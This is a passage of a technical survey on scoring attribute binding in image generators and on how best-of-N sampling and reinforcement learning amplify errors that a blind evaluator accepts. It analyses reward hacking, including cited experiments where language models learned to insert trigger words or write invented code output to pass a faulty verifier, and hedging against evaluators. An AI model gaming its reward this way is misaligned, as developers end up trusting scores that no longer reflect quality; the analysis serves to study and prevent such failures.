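### How to average the answers

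Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, combined the two approaches in a score called Soft-TIFA. It asks one question for each "atom" of the prompt, meaning an object, attribute, count or relation, and uses the probability p_i that the model assigns to the right answer. There are two ways to average these probabilities:

arithmetic mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

geometric mean = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N)^(1/N)

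Here is how they compare on invented probabilities for the four questions that test binding.

| Image | Cube? | Sphere? | Cube red? | Sphere blue? | Arithmetic | Geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Correct, in an unusual style | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Red cube, green sphere | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
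| Swapped | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

The arithmetic mean ranks the image with a green sphere above the correct image in an unusual style, because three confident answers make up for a clear failure. The geometric mean reverses this order, which is usually better for a reward, since a user who asked for a blue sphere gets no benefit from extra certainty that the other object is a cube.

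The geometric mean does not solve this problem, though. If a wrong image gets 0.95 on nine questions and 0.05 on the tenth, its geometric mean is 0.71, which still beats a correct image that gets 0.60 on every question. Taking the lowest probability would prevent this, but the score would then depend entirely on the model's least reliable answer. If all the questions are presence checks, the swapped image gets 0.95 under any of these rules.

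GenEval 2 avoids that last problem by generating its questions from templates. In the benchmark's code, Meta's *GenEval2*, the questions for "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" include "Are the bicycles white?" and "How many cows are in the image?". For a prompt with "a cube", the program also checks that there is only one. The running prompt would therefore have six questions, one each about the presence, colour and count of each object. Suppose each question scores 0.95 if the image passes and 0.05 if it fails. The swapped image fails the two colour questions, and the four-object image fails the two count questions even if it passes the colour questions. Both wrong images then get an arithmetic mean of 0.65 and a geometric mean of 0.36, compared with 0.95 for the correct image.

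To test these scores, Kamath and colleagues had people mark which atoms were right in images from eight generators. They calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct image scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. The table gives the results with each of two models answering the questions.

| Method | Qwen3-VL | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| TIFA | 91.6% | 86.6% |
| VQAScore | 92.4% | 91.2% |
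| Soft-TIFA, arithmetic mean | 93.0% | 88.4% |
| Soft-TIFA, geometric mean | 94.5% | 90.6% |

The geometric mean beats the arithmetic mean with both models. It is less clear whether decomposition beats a single question, because VQAScore did slightly better with GPT-4o.

These figures cover all kinds of errors, including wrong counts and positions, so they don't show how well each method rejects swapped images. AUROC also compares images across prompts. Generators got most of the atoms right in short prompts but almost never got every atom right in the longest ones, so a score that tends to fall with prompt length would have an AUROC above chance even if it couldn't rank two images for the same prompt.

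The accuracy of the answers also limits what any averaging rule can achieve. Even if the questions preserve the pairing, the model answering them may fail to recognize it in the image. On questions about actions such as chasing, Soft-TIFA gave four leading generators an average of 31%, while people gave them 65%.

### Early tests with known errors

Most developers of these metrics checked them against human ratings. Hu and colleagues, for example, reported a rank correlation of 0.60 for TIFA and 0.33 for CLIPScore. In 2024, two studies tested the metrics more directly and found less reason to prefer the ones that need more compute. Both studies used multimodal models that are now obsolete, so their numbers are mainly of historical interest.

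In *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, Saxon, Jahara and colleagues (2024) collected 165 prompts with 4 to 76 images each and sorted the images by number of errors. They measured how well each metric's ranking matched the error counts, with 100% meaning perfect agreement. Some images were made or chosen to contain errors, and others had mistakes that generators made on their own.

| Metric | All images | Generators' own mistakes |
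|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 71.4% | 69.3% |
| TIFA with mPLUG | 71.0% | 68.2% |
| TIFA with GPT-4V | 77.9% | 69.5% |
| DSG with mPLUG | 70.4% | 58.4% |
| DSG with GPT-4V | 79.6% | 73.0% |

Saxon and colleagues concluded that CLIPScore was often good enough, especially since it needed far less computation. But a bag-of-features score can detect many of the errors they used. In their example of a boy in a green shirt posing with fruit, one error is missing fruit and another is a blue shirt. Detecting these errors doesn't require knowing which object has which colour, so CLIPScore's good result is consistent with its failures on swapped captions.

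CLIPScore did even better on a second measure, which tests whether a metric gives different scores to images with different errors. It reached 91%, against 84% for DSG with GPT-4V. This measure ignores which group scores higher, and when each group has only one image, any difference in score counts as perfect separation. It therefore favours metrics like CLIPScore that almost never produce ties. The ranking measure has the opposite bias, as Saxon and colleagues acknowledge, because it penalizes a metric for giving different scores to images with the same number of errors.

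*What makes a good metric?* (Ross, Hall and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIPScore, TIFA, DSG and VPEval, the last of which has a language model write short programs that call detectors and other vision models. Replacing each image with a random one sharply lowered every metric's scores. A random image usually lacks the requested objects, so this shows that the metrics respond to whether objects are present, but not that they respond to whether attributes are paired with the right objects.

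Shuffling the words of the captions or questions lowered all the scores, but it lowered CLIPScore the least, as we would expect if CLIPScore depends mostly on which words occur. Ross and colleagues then had a language model answer the questions without any image. It did almost as well as the multimodal model, because the expected answer to nearly all the questions was "yes" or the first option.

This blind baseline means that a high average score is weak evidence that an image is right, although the multimodal model did use the images, since random images changed its answers. A model that always answers "yes" would give every image full marks and be useless as a reward. Ross and colleagues suggest including questions whose right answer is "no". For binding, the obvious choice is to ask whether one object has the other's colour, as in "Is the cube blue?".

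### When the judge is older than the generator

A metric that once matched human judgments can stop matching them as generators change. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift, and they measured it in the original GenEval by collecting 23,226 human judgments of images from eight generators. The table shows five of the generators, from oldest to newest.

| Generator | GenEval's score | People's score |
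|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

People ranked Gemini first, but GenEval scored it 6 points below Qwen-Image. The error rate on individual images is probably higher than the gaps in the table, because those gaps are differences between averages, where wrongly passed and wrongly failed images partly cancel out.

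Much of the drift comes from the detector. COCO photographs usually show dining tables from above, with chairs or people around them. GenEval failed a newer generator's correct image of a table because the detector misclassified the table as a bench. In another correct image, the detector labelled a toothbrush as a bird. Training against this reward would favor images that resemble COCO photographs over equally correct ones.

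Replacing the detector with a multimodal model doesn't solve the problem by itself. Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore with three Qwen models released between August 2024 and September 2025. Each model's scores matched human judgments well on images from generators older than the model, but less well on images from newer ones. The match declined less for Soft-TIFA with the geometric mean, possibly because simple questions are easier to answer about unfamiliar images. Kamath and colleagues expect that Soft-TIFA could also drift over a longer period.

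One precaution is to use a second judge. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) evaluates generators on GenEval 2 with both the official judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, and InternVL3.5-38B. This can reveal errors peculiar to one judge, but not errors that the questions don't cover, because both judges answer the same questions.

### Evaluators of 2026

Newer evaluators are trained specifically to judge images. Marjit and colleagues trained one, DynEval, in versions with 2 and 4 billion parameters, on 250,000 examples from a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B. Given a prompt and an image, DynEval writes questions about whether the image matches the prompt. It also lists the objects in the image and their relations, and uses this list to write questions about image quality. It then scores the image from 1 to 5 on each question. Across 11 benchmarks, its overall correlation with human judgment was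 higher than that of earlier evaluators. But because it writes the questions itself, its ability to detect a colour swap still depends on whether it asks about each object's colour.

*Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead used image labels from 80 art academy professionals for a judge built on Qwen3.6-27B. The judge scores 56 separate aspects of each image, and its rankings have a correlation of 0.92 with those of experts.

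Both results are encouraging, but neither overall correlation measures attribute errors separately. If few of the test images have swapped colours, an evaluator could miss every swap and still agree closely with people. There is not yet good evidence for which evaluator of 2026 is best at judging binding.

This probably matters more for long prompts than for short ones, where it is plausible that basic prompt following is largely saturated. Li and colleagues consider it largely saturated in general. On GenEval 2's longer prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 91% of attributes right and Qwen-Image 86%, but no generator got more than 36% of whole prompts right. Kamath and colleagues attribute many of the attribute errors to prompts that give different attributes to different objects. Generators have improved since those tests, but as binding errors become rarer, an evaluator needs to be more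 accurate to find them.

### Scoring the swapped prompt as well

As noted for the crossed tests, subtracting an image's score for the swapped prompt from its score for the real one cancels the preference b for that image. The result is a contrast score:

contrast(image) = s(prompt, image) − s(swapped prompt, image)

The correct image gets a higher contrast than the swapped one whenever the pairing effect g is greater than zero.

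Here are some invented scores from an evaluator that says "yes" too readily and slightly prefers attractive images.

| Image | Score for the prompt | Score for the swapped prompt | Contrast | Score plus contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but plain | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Swapped but attractive | 0.85 | 0.92 | −0.07 | 0.78 |
| Four objects | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| A dog | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

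The ordinary score ranks the correct image third. The contrast ranks it first, but gives the four-object image and a picture of a dog the same score, because each fits one prompt as well as the other. Adding the contrast to the ordinary score puts the correct image first and the dog last. The four-object image is still a close second, so the reward would also need a question about the number of objects.

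The contrast can't help if g is zero, as it is for an exact bag-of-features score. It is also less reliable when scores are close to 0 or 1, because an attractive image's score has little room to rise and the preference b no longer cancels exactly. Using log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of probabilities should reduce this problem.

Writing out every swapped prompt soon becomes impractical. It takes less work to apply the contrast to individual questions, asking whether each object has each colour. Four objects and four colours need only 16 questions, which together cover all 23 wrong pairings. If a model answered "yes" to both "Is the cube red?" and "Is the cube blue?" for the four-object image, that would be a sign that there is more than one cube.

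The case for the contrast score is inferred from this arithmetic, not from training a generator. A sensible first experiment would compare it with the ordinary score on crossed images, using an evaluator whose image score is well below its text score, because the subtraction is meant to correct a strong preference for certain images.

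## How selection and training amplify binding errors

Suppose a generator produces many images for the prompt "a red cube and a blue sphere". Of these, 20% are correct, 10% have the colours swapped, and 70% lack at least one requested colour or shape. A bag-of-features evaluator gives the correct and swapped images a score of 1 and the others a score of 0. The average score is 0.30, and a third of the images that score 1 have the colours swapped.

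Any optimizer that raises this score will reduce the share of images that lack something. The ratio of swapped to correct images starts at 1 to 2, and how it changes depends on the optimization method.

### Best-of-N sampling

If best-of-N sampling breaks ties at random, every passing image is equally likely to be selected. The chance that at least one of the N images passes is 1 − 0.7ᴺ, and two-thirds of the passing images are correct, so

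P(correct) = (2/3)(1 − 0.7ᴺ)

P(swapped) = (1/3)(1 − 0.7ᴺ)

With N = 4, the selected image is correct 51% of the time and has swapped attributes 25% of the time. More samples raise both figures, but the correct share never exceeds two-thirds.

Iyengar (2026) derived the general formula in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*. Let a be the probability that a sample is both correct and accepted, and s the probability that it is accepted. The chance of selecting a correct sample from N samples is then (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ). As N grows, this chance approaches a/s, the share of accepted samples that are correct. With 16 images, there is a 97% chance that at least one is correct but only a 66% chance of selecting a correct one. Iyengar reports a similar gap for a language model on mathematics problems, where at least one sample was right for 98% of the problems but a majority vote was right for only about 43%.

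The ceiling is lower for prompts the generator rarely gets right. If only 2% of the images were correct and 10% were still swapped, five in six passing images would be wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) finds the same pattern in mathematical reasoning, where answers that pass only after many attempts are more likely to be false positives.

If swapped images instead score even slightly higher than correct ones, best-of-N selects a swapped image whenever there is one among the N, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9ᴺ. It selects a correct image only when there is at least one correct image and no swapped ones, which happens with probability 0.9ᴺ − 0.7ᴺ. These probabilities are a case of the general formula in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024).

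| N | Correct, if scores tie | Swapped, if scores tie | Correct, if swapped scores higher | Swapped, if swapped scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| 4 | 51% | 25% | 42% | 34% |
| 16 | 66% | 33% | 18% | 81% |
| 64 | 67% | 33% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

With the preference, the share of correct outputs peaks at 42% when N = 5 and then falls, while the average score keeps rising. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a consistent preference of 0.001 does as much harm as one of 0.1.

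### Training with a penalty for leaving the base model

In reinforcement learning, developers often penalize the policy for moving away from the base model. If π₀(y) is the base model's probability of producing image y, r(y) is the image's score and π(y) is its new probability, training tries to maximize

Σ π(y)·r(y) − β Σ π(y)·ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

The second sum is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β determines how heavily it counts. To find the best policy, we add a term λ(Σ π(y) − 1), which keeps the probabilities summing to 1, and set the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero:

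r(y) − β(ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the same derivation and describes the result as exponentially tilting the base policy by the reward. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers in control theory and reinforcement learning had derived the formula by 2010, and those working on language models largely rediscovered it.

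Z cancels when we compare two outcomes:

π(swapped)/π(correct) = π₀(swapped)/π₀(correct) × exp((r_swapped − r_correct)/β)

If the evaluator's score doesn't depend on the pairing, the two scores are equal, so the last factor is 1 and training leaves the odds at 1 to 2 for any β. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) make this point about equally rewarded outputs in general.

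The share of swapped images still rises. With β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the weight of every passing image by exp(10), or about 22,000. The weights are then about 4,405 for correct images, 2,203 for swapped ones and 0.7 for the rest, so 66.7% of the images are correct and 33.3% are swapped, more than three times the previous share of swapped images. The average score is 0.9999, so a developer who looked only at the score would think that the generator almost never failed.

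If swapped images score 1.1 instead of 1, their weight becomes 0.1 × exp(11), or about 5,987, and their share rises to 58%. A weaker penalty raises their share further.

| β | Correct | Swapped | Lacking a feature | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 10% | 70% | 0.31 |
| 1 | 35% | 19% | 45% | 0.57 |
| 0.26 | 55% | 41% | 4% | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 42% | 58% | 0% | 1.06 |
| 0.05 | 21% | 79% | 0% | 1.08 |
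| 0.02 | 1% | 99% | 0% | 1.10 |

The size of the preference matters here, unlike in best-of-N. Swapped images become more common than correct ones when their scores are higher by more than β·ln 2, which is about 0.07 for β = 0.1.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies the tendency of language models to agree with users' false beliefs, but its result holds for any unwanted property. Training with the KL penalty makes the property more common exactly when the base model's outputs with the property have a higher average exp(r/β) than those without it, where r is the score and β is the strength of the penalty. This is nearly the same as comparing average scores when the penalty is strong, but when it is weak, a few outputs with very high scores can determine the outcome.

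An evaluator can therefore prefer correct images on average and still reward swaps. Suppose nine in ten swapped images score 0.9 and the tenth, perhaps an especially attractive one, scores 1.3. Swapped images then average 0.94, while a correct image scores 1.0. With β = 1, training slightly reduces the ratio of swapped to correct images, from 0.50 to 0.47. With β = 0.1, training raises the ratio from 0.50 to 1.17, so swapped images outnumber correct ones. A test of an evaluator should report how often a swapped image beats a correct one and by how much, as well as the average difference.

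### Policy gradient without the penalty

Some training runs use no penalty. To see what happens then, we can treat correct, swapped and incomplete images as three outcomes and give each an adjustable number zᵢ, called a logit. The probability of outcome i is the softmax

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

and the average reward is J = Σ pᵢrᵢ. Raising zᵢ raises pᵢ and lowers the other probabilities in proportion, so

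∂J/∂zᵢ = pᵢ(rᵢ − J)

Gradient ascent changes each logit at this rate. The term aᵢ = rᵢ − J is the outcome's advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Since ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = zᵢ − zⱼ, the ratio of two outcomes changes according to

d/dt ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) prove in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that training can favor the more common of two outcomes with the same reward. Equal rewards give both outcomes the same advantage a, so their relative growth rates differ by a(pᵢ − pⱼ), where pᵢ and pⱼ are their probabilities. While some images still fail, a is positive for those that pass. The more common passing outcome therefore grows faster, because the policy produces and reinforces it more often.

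In the original example, this helps the developer because correct images are twice as common as swapped ones. But suppose the base model instead produces 10% correct images and 20% swapped ones. We can calculate what happens because exp(−z_correct) − exp(−z_swapped) stays constant during training.

| Training time (arbitrary units) | Correct | Swapped | Lacking a feature | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
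| 0 | 10% | 20% | 70% | 0.30 |
| 6 | 17% | 60% | 23% | 0.77 |
| 14 | 13% | 80% | 7% | 0.93 |
| 39 | 8% | 90% | 2% | 0.98 |
| 198 | 4% | 96% | 0.3% | 0.997 |

The share of correct images first rises with the score, then falls below its starting point, even though the evaluator never scores a swapped image above a correct one. The drift slows as failures become rare, because the advantage of a passing image equals the share of images that fail. Stopping early would therefore prevent much of the damage, but the score can't be used to tell when to stop.

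Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach the same conclusion for GRPO, a popular training method that generates several outputs for each prompt and compares each output's reward with the group's average. Among the correct answers to a prompt, the one with the highest initial probability eventually dominates. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that, without a KL penalty and with small enough steps, a model trained with GRPO eventually produces a single outcome.

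These results are idealized because the calculation assumes that training follows the average gradient. A real run estimates the gradient from a few samples, so chance can decide which outcome dominates. In controlled GRPO runs with three equally correct answers, *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that the policy narrows to one answer even when it starts with nearly equal probabilities. Unequal starting probabilities make this faster and more predictable. Once an answer is too rare to appear among the samples, its probability can't recover.

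The calculation also gives each outcome its own logit. A real generator uses the same parameters for every prompt, so what it learns about red cubes may improve or worsen how it draws red spheres. The extra factor pᵢ depends on the update rule. Rad and colleagues show that if each step carries a KL penalty for moving away from the current policy, the ratio changes at the rate aᵢ − aⱼ, which is zero when the rewards are equal. Sinha and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they say that the drift occurs regardless of KL regularization. Their equation is correct for the plain gradient, but a penalty for leaving the base model changes the objective, and the best policy then keeps the base model's odds between equally rewarded outcomes.

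Methods that preserve variety would not solve the binding problem. Sinha and colleagues divide each outcome's reward by its frequency, so that outcomes end up with shares proportional to their rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good outputs that the base model rarely produces. If the evaluator can't detect which attribute belongs to which object, both methods count swapped images as good, and at best they would make half the images correct. Even that would require treating correct and swapped images as different outcomes, and a bag-of-features score can't tell them apart.

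### Random errors and learnable errors

Theories of noisy rewards can make a blind evaluator look harmless. Rad and colleagues assume that the evaluator makes random errors, and summarize its quality by

J = true positive rate − false positive rate

where J is now Youden's index, not the average reward. If J is above zero, they find, errors slow training but do not change where it ends. In the example where swaps are more common, the evaluator accepts every correct image and 20 of every 90 wrong ones, so J is 1 − 0.22 = 0.78. If its errors were random, training would eventually eliminate the wrong images.

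But the errors are systematic, because the evaluator accepts every swapped image and rejects every incomplete one. J is zero for telling correct images from swapped ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones, which depend on a property of the response. A policy can learn to produce that property, and it can exploit a false positive if it produces the property often enough for training to reinforce it.

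In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how systematic verifier errors affect training. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on arithmetic problems. With a correct verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. In other runs, the verifier also acted as a presence check, accepting any answer that contained a particular word.

The result depended on the word. With "Certainly", the models mostly kept reasoning correctly and added the word at the start, and accuracy levelled off below that of normal training. With "python", they learned to write code followed by an invented output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases and measured whether answers that contained the phrase were initially more accurate than average. When the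 phrase was common, accuracy collapsed if the phrase was linked to wrong answers and levelled off if it was linked to right ones. Rare phrases linked to wrong answers usually faded.

This experiment isn't about binding, but it supports the general account. It also suggests that a low overall error rate offers little protection, because a small error that always points in one direction can be worse than a larger, balanced one. When the verifier accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one, accuracy plateaued. Accepting only those on one side of the right answer did more harm, especially to OLMo, even though the verifier then made fewer errors at the start.

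### Three conditions for exploitation

An evaluator that cannot detect binding errors lets them through, but training systematically increases the ratio of swapped to correct images only if at least one of three further conditions holds.

- **The wrong pairing is more common.** Policy gradient without a penalty then reinforces it more often. Best-of-N with random ties and training with the KL penalty preserve the ratio.
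- **The wrong pairing is cheaper to produce.** If the reward includes a charge for length, time or computation, a saving of 0.1 has the same effect as a score that is 0.1 higher.
- **The evaluator slightly prefers the wrong pairing.** This affects all three optimizers. The preference may have nothing to do with binding, for example if swapped images happen to be more attractive or if typical colours raise their similarity score.

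An unusual request could meet the first and third conditions at once. Given "a purple lemon and a yellow eggplant", the base generator will probably draw a yellow lemon and a purple eggplant more often than the requested colours, and an evaluator that favours typical colours would score that swapped image higher. If the swapped image is twice as common as the correct one and scores 0.1 higher, training with β = 0.1 raises its odds against the correct image from 2 to 1 to 2 × exp(0.1/0.1), or about 5.4 to 1.

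The second condition matters less for image generators, which usually spend the same computation on every image. It could matter more for agents that write text, since checking which fact belongs to which person or source takes extra work. But an outcome can also be easier to produce because there are more ways to reach it. Sinha and colleagues used GRPO to train a policy to move across a grid to either of two goals with equal rewards, one with 35 routes to it and the other with 7. The policy reached both goals early in training but ended up going to the one with 35 routes almost every time, even with a bonus for variety.

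Training can also reduce binding errors. If the evaluator reliably scores correct images 0.1 higher than swapped ones, training with β = 0.1 changes the odds of swapped to correct from 1 to 2 to about 1 to 5.4, so that swapped images make up 16%. Even a weak ability to detect the pairing therefore helps, provided that no other preference outweighs it.

### Hedging

A policy can also satisfy the evaluator by producing every combination of attribute and object, as in the four-object image from the previous section. This hedging can work even against an evaluator that rejects swapped images, as long as the evaluator does not count the objects.

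Suppose a generator that draws two objects gets the pairing right with probability q, and the evaluator gives a correct image 1 and a swapped one 0. The average reward for drawing two objects is then q. If the evaluator subtracts h for the extra objects, a four-object image earns 1 − h every time. Hedging pays when

h < 1 − q

If the generator gets the pairing right two-thirds of the time (q = 2/3), hedging is worthwhile at any penalty below 1/3. If it gets the pairing right 95% of the time, a penalty above 0.05 is enough to discourage hedging. This assumes the generator can't choose the pairing reliably. If it could, it would earn the full reward by drawing the correct image, and hedging would gain nothing.

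Hedging becomes more awkward as prompts name more objects. To cover every pairing of n colours with n shapes, an image needs n² objects, so a prompt with four objects would require 16. A reward for appearance would probably penalize the clutter. In text, a policy could hedge more easily by giving two incompatible answers in the same response.

These predictions come from the scoring rules, not from a training run. The closest evidence is from Egashira and colleagues, who alternated between the faulty verifier and a correct one. The models usually learned to include the trigger word alongside correct reasoning, which satisfied both verifiers. This was harmless because the extra word didn't make the answer wrong, whereas an extra blue cube does make the image wrong.

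### Gradients through the evaluator

Best-of-N and policy gradient learn only from the scores of images that the generator has actually produced. Many image evaluators are neural networks, so a developer can also calculate how each pixel affects the score and pass this information back through the generator. If x is the image and θ stands for the generator's parameters, the chain rule gives

∂r/∂θ = (∂r/∂x)(∂x/∂θ)

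The generator can use the score's gradient to determine how to change each image, even if it has never produced a better one. But a gradient cannot supply information that the score lacks. In the earlier additive example, the correct and swapped images have the same vector, so the gradient can make the picture redder or its cube more recognizable, but it does not indicate which object should be red.

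Gradients from an evaluator that is only slightly sensitive to which colour goes with which object may not help much. To change a blue cube and a red sphere into a red cube and a blue sphere, the image has to pass through intermediate versions, perhaps with two purple objects. If those score lower than either clear pairing, small steps uphill will lead back to the swapped image. Sampling can avoid this problem because the generator may produce both pairings from different starting noise. The gradient can also steadily increase unrelated features that raise the score, such as strong colours, in every image, so direct gradients are likely to exploit these features faster than they correct a swap.

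Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, show how such a preference can diverge from quality. After 400 steps of training against CLIP alone, an image generator's CLIP score was 7.3% higher, but its scores from two models of human preference, HPS and HP, were 2.8% and 4.4% lower. These two scores measure general preference, so their decline is not evidence of more binding errors.

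Ba and colleagues attribute reward hacking partly to the use of one target score for every prompt, although some prompts allow higher scores than others. The loss they criticize subtracts the reward from a constant target, which doesn't affect the gradient and so can't by itself push training in the wrong direction. They argue more convincingly that this loss keeps rewarding higher scores after an image is as good as its prompt allows.

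Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, searched for starting noise that leads to high-scoring images. On ImageNet, following the score's gradient had no significant advantage over repeatedly trying small random changes, and it took more computation. They also observed what they call verifier hacking with ordinary best-of-N, which reduced the variety of images as the search grew. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) finds that images from generators trained by reinforcement learning can also become more alike, even when the randomness in the generation process stays constant.

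### Relation to reward overoptimization

In the usual account of reward overoptimization, the measured score keeps rising while true quality rises and then falls. The worked example produces this pattern if swapped images score higher, or if they are more common and training uses plain policy gradient. If the scores tie exactly, true quality levels off under best-of-N and under training with the KL penalty. A rising score with flat quality still counts as reward hacking in the broad sense used here, but stopping earlier would not have given better images.

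A blind score is hackable under the formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, because a policy that always swaps the colours would raise the average score from 0.30 to 1 and lower the share of correct images from 20% to zero. Whether training produces such a policy depends on the base model, the optimizer and anything else the evaluator rewards.

Studies of overoptimization often plot quality against the KL divergence from the base model. For best-of-N, they commonly calculate the divergence as ln N − (N − 1)/N, but Beirami and colleagues proved that this is only an upper bound. The bound can be very loose when many images tie. In the blind example, the formula gives 0.64 for N = 4 and 3.6 for N = 100. The actual divergence is 0.45 for N = 4 and can never exceed ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2, because further samples change almost nothing once almost every selected image passes. A plot based on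 the formula would show the divergence still growing at constant quality after the actual divergence had leveled off.

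## What happened when generators and agents were optimized

In theory, an evaluator that can't tell which attribute belongs to which object will accept images with swapped attributes, and an optimizer can then make such images more common. Experiments with real generators and agents test this only indirectly, because they usually report how often attributes are correct. That average doesn't distinguish a swapped colour from an invented colour or a missing object.

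### Picking the best of many images

Two studies from 2025 tested search on T2I-CompBench, a benchmark with separate prompts for colour, shape and texture. The benchmark uses a question-answering model, BLIP-VQA, to check each object together with its attribute and give a score from 0 to 1. An image that swaps two objects' attributes should therefore score badly, but so should one that gives an object some other wrong attribute or leaves it out.

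Ma and colleagues generated 64 images for each prompt with FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter model, and kept the one with the highest score. In *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025) chose from 195 images generated by Infinity-2B, which has 2 billion parameters. The ensemble in the table picks the image with the best average rank on the three scores listed above it.

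| Images chosen by | FLUX.1-dev: colour | Shape | Texture | Infinity-2B: colour | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Aesthetic score | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| CLIPScore | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| ImageReward | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Ensemble | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
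| LLaVA-OneVision | – | – | – | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

CLIPScore helped in every category even though CLIP barely detects which attribute belongs to which object. This fits the earlier best-of-N arithmetic, in which a bag-of-features score raises the shares of both correct images and images with swapped attributes. The benchmark's average reflects only the rise in correct images.

ImageReward produced the largest gains in both studies. Riise and colleagues recommend it for attributes, partly because it is 20 times as fast as LLaVA-OneVision, a multimodal judge. But ImageReward and BLIP-VQA both build on BLIP, so they may make some of the same mistakes, which could explain ImageReward's lead of 0.02 over LLaVA-OneVision. LLaVA-OneVision also gave yes-or-no verdicts, which left many images tied. When Riise and colleagues broke the ties with ImageReward, the colour score was 0.84, the same as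 with ImageReward alone.

Both studies report verifier hacking, Ma and colleagues' term for search that overfits to a verifier's biases. On DrawBench, a set of 200 varied prompts, choosing FLUX.1-dev images by aesthetic score raised that score from 5.79 to 6.38 but lowered CLIPScore from 0.71 to 0.69. Choosing by CLIPScore raised CLIPScore to 0.82 but lowered the aesthetic score to 5.68. A more intensive search on Infinity-2B raised the aesthetic score from 6.06 to 7.75 and lowered CLIPScore from 0.71 to 0.67.

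These results show a trade-off between looks and prompt following, but they don't measure binding. The damage was also limited. A Gemini model that graded the FLUX.1-dev images on five aspects gave about 86 out of 100 to images chosen by either score, compared with 84 without search. Ma and colleagues note that search only selects from what the generator already produces, whereas training changes the generator.

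The most direct evidence on binding comes from GenEval's two-object colour attribution task. Riise and colleagues used it to test beam search on Infinity, which builds an image in 13 steps from coarse to fine. In the version with 195 images, the search keeps three partial images at each step, completes each in five ways, scores the results and continues from the best three. Beam search raised success on the task from 55% to 74%.

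Part of this gain probably comes from drawing both objects more often. On prompts that name two objects without colours, success rose from 78% to 97%. If those rates also held for the colour prompts, the share of images with both colours right, among those with both objects, would have risen only from 71% (55/78) to 76% (74/97). This is a rough estimate because the two tasks use different prompts, but it suggests that search fixed missing objects much more than wrong colours.

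### Training on the attribute score itself

Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning*, trained Stable Diffusion 2 directly on T2I-CompBench's scores. Their method, LOOP, generates K images for each prompt and compares each image's reward with the average of the others:

aᵢ = rᵢ − (1/(K − 1)) Σ rⱼ, summed over the other images j

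Training makes images with a positive aᵢ more likely. Suppose K = 4, with one correct image, one swapped and two incomplete. If a bag-of-features reward gives them 1, 1, 0 and 0, aᵢ is +0.67 for the correct and swapped images and −0.67 for the incomplete ones. If only the correct image earns a reward of 1, its aᵢ is +1 and the other three have −0.33. The method therefore discourages swaps only to the extent that the reward does.

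On prompts that were not in the training set, LOOP also beat DDPO, an earlier method that learns from one image per prompt.

| Model | Colour | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Trained with DDPO | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Trained with LOOP, K = 4 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

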